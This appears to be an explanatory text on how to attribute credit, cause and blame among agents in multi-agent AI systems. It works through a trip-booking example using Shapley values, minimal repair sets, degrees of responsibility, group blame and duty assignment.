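Shapley values can also reveal contributions that a count of completed tasks would miss. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes propose plans and help judge one another's proposals before the system chooses one agent to do the task. The largest agent had the highest Shapley value in every group of tasks, even where the system chose smaller agents more often, because the large agent's judgements helped the system choose well. When the agents could learn from stored experience, the largest agent's value fell and the smaller agents' values generally rose.

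### Does a low value show that an agent is useless?

A low credit value shows only that an agent added little to the measured outcome on the tasks tested, compared with a particular substitute. The measured outcome may not include what the agent was meant to contribute.

Suppose a different trip-booking team needs both its flight agent and its hotel agent to succeed. In 1% of trips, its checker catches a wrong date before the supervisor spends €600 on non-refundable bookings. The team's success rate is 90% with the checker and 89% without it, so the checker's removal score is 0.01. Its Shapley value is only about 0.003, because it adds nothing in the two thirds of orders where it joins before at least one of the booking agents. The flight and hotel agents each have a Shapley value of about 0.448.

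The checker prevents an average loss of 1% × €600 = €6 per trip and costs perhaps €0.05 to run, even though the figures above make it look useless. Dividing the avoided losses instead of the successes would give it a Shapley value of €2, still less than the €6 the traveller would lose on average if the developer removed it.

A test of 100 ordinary trips has a 37% chance of containing no wrong date and so missing this benefit entirely. The evaluator can instead test ordinary trips and trips with a planted wrong date separately, then combine the results:

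*checker's value = 0.99 × its value on ordinary trips + 0.01 × its value on wrong-date trips*

Additivity justifies this calculation, but the evaluator has to estimate the 1% from real trips, and the planted errors should resemble real ones.

An agent can have a low value because it makes mistakes, but a good agent can also have one because its job is small or rarely needed. Xia and colleagues have a model rewrite the instructions of the lowest-valued agent whenever its value falls below a threshold. This may help an agent that makes mistakes, but a good agent's instructions may need no change.

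Before removing an agent, the developer should run the team without it on both ordinary and difficult cases, let the other agents adapt, and compare costs and success rates. If the differences are close to zero, with narrow intervals, removal is probably safe. After removing the agent, the developer should recalculate the other agents' removal scores, because one of them may have become the only agent that can do a necessary job.

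## When a result cannot be assigned to one agent

To attribute a failure, an evaluator looks for a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Some failed runs contain no such mistake, and others lack the evidence needed to identify it. The evaluator can still report something useful, but it will usually be a set of changes, a probability or a range instead of one agent's name.

### Two agents that each break the budget

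Suppose the supervisor divides the traveller's €700 in advance, allowing €300 for the flights and €360 for the hotel, with €40 to spare. The two booking agents work at the same time, and each overspends by €100.

| Agent corrected | Flights | Hotel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €400 | €460 | €860 |
| Flight agent only | €300 | €460 | €760 |
| Hotel agent only | €400 | €360 | €760 |
| Both | €300 | €360 | €660 |

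Correcting only one agent leaves the trip over budget, so neither made a decisive error. A developer who tests one correction at a time might conclude that neither agent's overspending mattered. Philosophers call a result like this overdetermined, because it has more than one sufficient cause.

The evaluator can instead report the smallest sets of corrections that would have made the run succeed. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the full collection of these sets the minimal repair family. For this trip, the family contains one set, which corrects both the flight agent and the hotel agent. If the supervisor had left €150 to spare, the trip would have gone over budget only because both agents overspent. Correcting either agent would then have been enough, so the family would contain two sets with one agent in each. The developer needs to know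 which case applies, because the first requires two repairs and the second requires only one.

To find the family, Li and colleagues discard events that could not have affected the result, then replay the run, correcting one remaining event at a time. They then test pairs of events from different agents. In 90 simulated workflows, the method found every family with an average of 25 replays, compared with 56 for an exhaustive search. Correcting only one event at a time found none of the families that required two corrections. The test favored the method, because the workflows fit its search rules and the researchers supplied the corrected messages. When they hid 10% of the links between events, the method recovered only 55% of the families exactly.

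The method also skips pairs in which one event influences the other, so it would miss the overspending if the hotel agent's allowance depended on what the flight agent had spent. With only two suspects, the evaluator can run all four combinations in the table.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for auditing failures in groups of AI agents and robots, give each agent a degree of responsibility:

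*degree = 1 / (1 + number of other corrections needed before this one makes a difference)*

Each booking agent gets a degree of 1/2, because correcting one makes a difference only if the other is corrected too. With €150 to spare, each would get a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares. The Shapley value would give each agent half the responsibility in both cases, so it would not show whether correcting one agent is enough.

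### The blame of a group

An agent can help cause a result without being to blame for it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a definition for a single agent that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In a slightly simplified form, it compares what the agent did with each alternative:

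*blame = (increase in the chance of the bad result) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N*

The agent's blame is the highest value among the alternatives. N is larger than any of the costs and determines how much a high cost excuses the agent. The calculation uses either the chances the agent believed at the time or those society thinks it should have believed.

This definition gives a strange answer for some groups. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen who share a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes that his own restraint would make almost no difference. Under the definition, each then has almost no blame, although together they killed all the fish.

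The booking agents are in the same position if each expects the other to overspend. But suppose the flight agent had good reason to think the hotel agent had only a 10% chance of overspending. By overspending, the flight agent raised the chance of breaking the budget from 10% to 100%, so its blame could be as high as 0.9. The flight agent can be blameworthy even though correcting it would not have changed the result.

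To find a group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern ask what its members could have achieved by coordinating:

*group blame = (reduction in the chance of the bad result) × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N*

Again, the highest value counts. The fishermen bear little blame if they share no language and cannot coordinate, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. They choose it because it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a third property, which is that an agent's own blame never falls when it adds more to the blame of every group.

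Friedenberg and Halpern's definition can be applied to overspending agents, though they do not discuss this case. Suppose both agents were certain to overspend. Together, they could have reduced the chance of exceeding the budget from 100% to 10% through longer searches costing €0.05, and N is €0.50. Their group blame is 0.9 × (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.81. Neither could have prevented the result alone, so each receives half, or about 0.41.

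Now suppose we include the supervisor, which could have achieved the same reduction alone, at the same cost, by checking the total before each payment. If no larger group could have done better, the shares still add up to 0.81, but the supervisor receives 0.54 and each booking agent about 0.14, because the supervisor would not have needed anyone's help.

The degree of blame depends heavily on the beliefs and costs the evaluator enters. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, five members of a seven-person committee vote down a useful bill. One member who voted no has a blame of 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. Even a member who voted yes can have a blame of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. A language model's beliefs are hard to establish, so the evaluator might use failure rates from earlier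 runs instead.

The definition also allows only one action per agent, which suits two bookings but not a long run. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a deeper objection from the philosopher D. E. Cooper. He argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members, just as no single ingredient accounts for a fixed part of a stew's flavour. If he is right about a particular failure, the evaluator should report the team's 0.81 without dividing it among the agents.

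The traveller may not need responsibility to be divided. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties. That party must then try to recover part of it from the others.

### Acceptable steps that produce a bad trip

In the original Copenhagen run, each step might seem acceptable given what the agent taking it knew. The flight agent did not know that the hotel booking depended on the landing time, and the hotel agent never saw that time. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, hold that an agent or group is to blame for a result only if it knew how to prevent it. No single agent meets this condition. Whether the team meets it depends on whether a group "knows" facts that different agents hold separately. On Friedenberg and Halpern's account, the team could still bear considerable blame, because one short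 message would have given one agent both facts.

The evaluator can report the missing message as a fault in how the team passes on information. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) describes a way to test for such a fault. The evaluator keeps the run fixed up to a chosen step, then compares continuations with one of the team's mechanisms intact, broken, or restored. For the trip-booking team, the mechanism could be a rule that every flight report includes the times. If success falls without the rule and recovers with it, the rule affects success, even if no agent disobeyed an instruction.

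An evaluator can have good reason to report a fault in the team without naming an agent. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that when agents exist only to serve a common goal, the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system.

A language model used as a judge may name an agent even when no single agent is responsible. Du and Chen gave simulated accidents that were nobody's fault to judges running on Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model. The judges named a culprit in every run, although their instructions explicitly allowed the answer "none". Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should include some failures without a culprit when testing a judge.

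### Failures that happen only sometimes

If the same team succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, the evaluator can describe an agent's responsibility as a change in probability. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction without braking. The cars crash only if neither stops. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance.

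| Cars that do not brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12% (0.2 × 0.6) |
| First car only | 60% |
| Second car only | 20% |
| Both | 100% |

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to average the effect of each car's decision not to brake over two cases, one where the other car brakes and one where it doesn't. The first car's responsibility is ½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first car is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The two values add up to 0.88, and Mu and Najib assign the remaining 0.12 to neither car because that risk would have existed even if both had braked.

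Suppose 30% of the trip-booking team's runs fail, and 5% would still fail with the best possible instructions. The evaluator can divide the 25-point difference among the agents and report the other 5 points as unavoidable with the present tools. In practice, the evaluator knows only the best instructions tried so far, so the unavoidable part could be smaller than 5 points.

A change in the failure rate doesn't show what caused a particular failure. Suppose that telling the flight agent to report the landing time reduces failures from 30% to 10%. This instruction would have prevented at least two thirds of the original failures, (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30. But the evaluator can't tell from these rates whether it would have prevented last Tuesday's failure.

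### An unclear request or a late change

The traveller can also contribute to a failure. Suppose a traveller asks only for "a hotel for the conference" but also wants the night before it. If the team fails on 40% of attempts with this wording and on 10% when the request lists the nights, the wording adds 30 percentage points to the failure rate.

The evaluator should also test the vague request with a supervisor that must ask which nights the traveller wants. If the failure rate falls to 12%, the supervisor is the component to repair. The traveller's wording helped cause the failures, but this fix doesn't depend on travellers writing better requests.

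After a late change, the evaluator should compare the result with the best one still possible at that point. For example, a traveller might add a third day after the team has paid for non-refundable flights. If the cheapest valid trip now costs €820, no agent is responsible for exceeding the original €700 budget. But the team may be responsible if it spends €900, or if it spends €820 without asking the traveller first.

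*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) works through a web-browsing example in which the user's share of responsibility is negligible, unless the user authorised the action or knew the risk beforehand. This is a sensible default, but it is a proposal rather than a finding about how users or courts judge such cases.

Approving the bookings doesn't necessarily make the traveller responsible for them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns of "moral crumple zones", in which people take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. A traveller who approves "hotel, Tuesday to Wednesday" without seeing the landing time has not knowingly agreed to spend a night without a room.

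### Harm that builds up over many sessions

A user may come to trust a team of agents too much even though no step failed. Suppose a traveller checks the team's bookings on 80% of trips at first, but on only 20% after twenty trips without a mistake. On the next trip, the hotel agent books the wrong date and the traveller doesn't notice. The evaluator can trace the wrong date to the hotel agent, but the traveller began checking less over trips that all succeeded, and removing any one of those trips would hardly have changed the habit.

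The evaluator can still find out whether a version of the team causes such a change. This requires randomly assigning people to different versions, or to no team, and following them for months. At intervals, the evaluator would measure how often they check bookings and notice a planted mistake, and how well they plan a trip alone. The group without a team is necessary because every version might encourage dependence. The result would show how a version affects its users in general, but not which agent or session changed a particular traveller's habits. The experiments on users' conformity were too short to show how large this effect might be.

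### Agents that belong to different companies

When several companies run the agents, the evaluator may be unable to get evidence that exists. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive situation, an organisation has less control over the whole system and probably sees less of the other agents' work, perhaps only the messages they send.

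The evaluator can then report a range for each agent's degree of responsibility. Suppose a hotel company runs the hotel agent and releases neither its log nor the final charge. The flight agent spent €400 instead of €300, and no suitable room costs less than €360, so the trip is over budget whatever the hotel agent spent. If the hotel agent spent €360, the flight agent's degree of responsibility is 1 and the hotel agent's is 0. If it spent €460, both degrees are 1/2. The range is therefore 1/2 to 1 for the flight agent and 0 to 1/2 for the hotel agent.

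Du and Chen use ranges like these when records are missing. They also propose a shared record in which each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. Any company can check the record, and nobody can change it unnoticed. If someone deletes a message, the ranges widen, but the deletion can't raise the lower limit for an agent whose own messages are all intact. The companies must agree to keep this record, though, and it doesn't capture influence that passes between agents in other ways. If the models run on a commercial provider's servers, the evaluator may have to rely on statistical evidence from repeated runs instead of exact replays.

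Attribution also matters for liability. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 report by Reuel and colleagues, lists attributing downstream effects to individual agents as an open problem. It notes that determining which agents or systems, if any, can be held responsible for an action is harder when no single agent is the whole cause. It calls for techniques to monitor each agent's contribution and cites Friedenberg and Halpern's work.

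Since then, researchers have made partial progress by developing benchmarks of failed runs, methods for finding joint repairs, and records that are hard to falsify. Most tests used simulations or teams whose full records the researchers controlled. Evidence from disputes between real companies is still lacking. Better records also would not settle the legal questions. For example, AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* asks whether an agent's actions bind the user under contract law.

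### Cause, blame and repair

A report on a failure should answer three questions separately. These are the answers for the trip on which both booking agents overspent:

| Question | How to decide | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the result? | Change the agents' actions, alone and together | Both overspends, each with a degree of 1/2 |
| Who is to blame? | Ask who had the job of preventing it, and could have done so at a reasonable cost | Mainly the supervisor, if it was supposed to check the total |
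| What should the developer repair? | Find the change that most improves future trips for its cost | Perhaps add a program that blocks any payment above the budget |

The best repair may be to add a component that didn't exist during the run and so can't be to blame. Blame also requires more than causation. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), people judging responsibility consider whether someone could control or foresee the outcome, and people judging blame also consider excuses and justifications.

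As in negligence law, Du and Chen ask separately whether the agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach affected the result, and how much harm followed. If the checker skips its check on a trip with no errors, for example, it has breached a duty without causing harm, though the developer might still want to repair it before the next trip. Calling a software agent blameworthy only means that it failed to do an assigned job, and any compensation has to come from a person or a company.

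### Assigning duties before a run

If nobody assigns duties in advance, the developer can later choose which agent to blame by deciding what each one should have done. When Du and Chen kept the causes of failures the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was at fault changed in 69.8% of cases. Chen and colleagues' rule for attributing failures has the same weakness, because under it, a checker is at fault only if someone expected it to catch the error.

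Duties also make omissions easier to see. In one set of Du and Chen's simulated accidents, a machine hit a worker because nobody had sent a required stop command. Language model judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless their instructions listed the party that had failed to send the command as a possible culprit.

Du and Chen also tested a team that solved mathematics problems, scoring each method by how far its degrees of responsibility were from reference degrees treated as correct. Audita's error was 0.41 without duties and 0.16 with them. But the reference degrees came from the same duty-based definition, which favours Audita. The Shapley value had an error of 0.22 without duties, and it did better than Audita with the smallest model tested.

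For the trip-booking team, the developer could assign these duties:

- The flight agent reports the time of each landing and departure.
- The supervisor orders a room for every night between landing and leaving, and checks the total before each payment.
- The checker compares the request with the airline's and the hotel's own confirmations.

The log should show whether each agent did its duty, but the developer can't foresee every failure. A developer who had never considered a midnight landing would probably not have required the flight agent to report the landing time.

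An agent can also fulfill all its duties and still make a mistake. Du and Chen prove that when this is possible, no standard based only on the agents' records can both clear every agent that fulfilled its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. The evaluator may then have to report that the team failed although every agent fulfilled its duties.

A duty is also of little use if the agent lacks the information or power to carry it out. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes supervisors that have nominal authority but see little of the other agents' reasoning, while those agents control the work without seeing the wider context. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the cause of a failure, checks whether the agent could have acted correctly at the step in question. A developer can make the same check before assigning a duty. If the booking agents can pay before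 the supervisor sees the prices, making the supervisor responsible for the total won't protect the traveller's budget.
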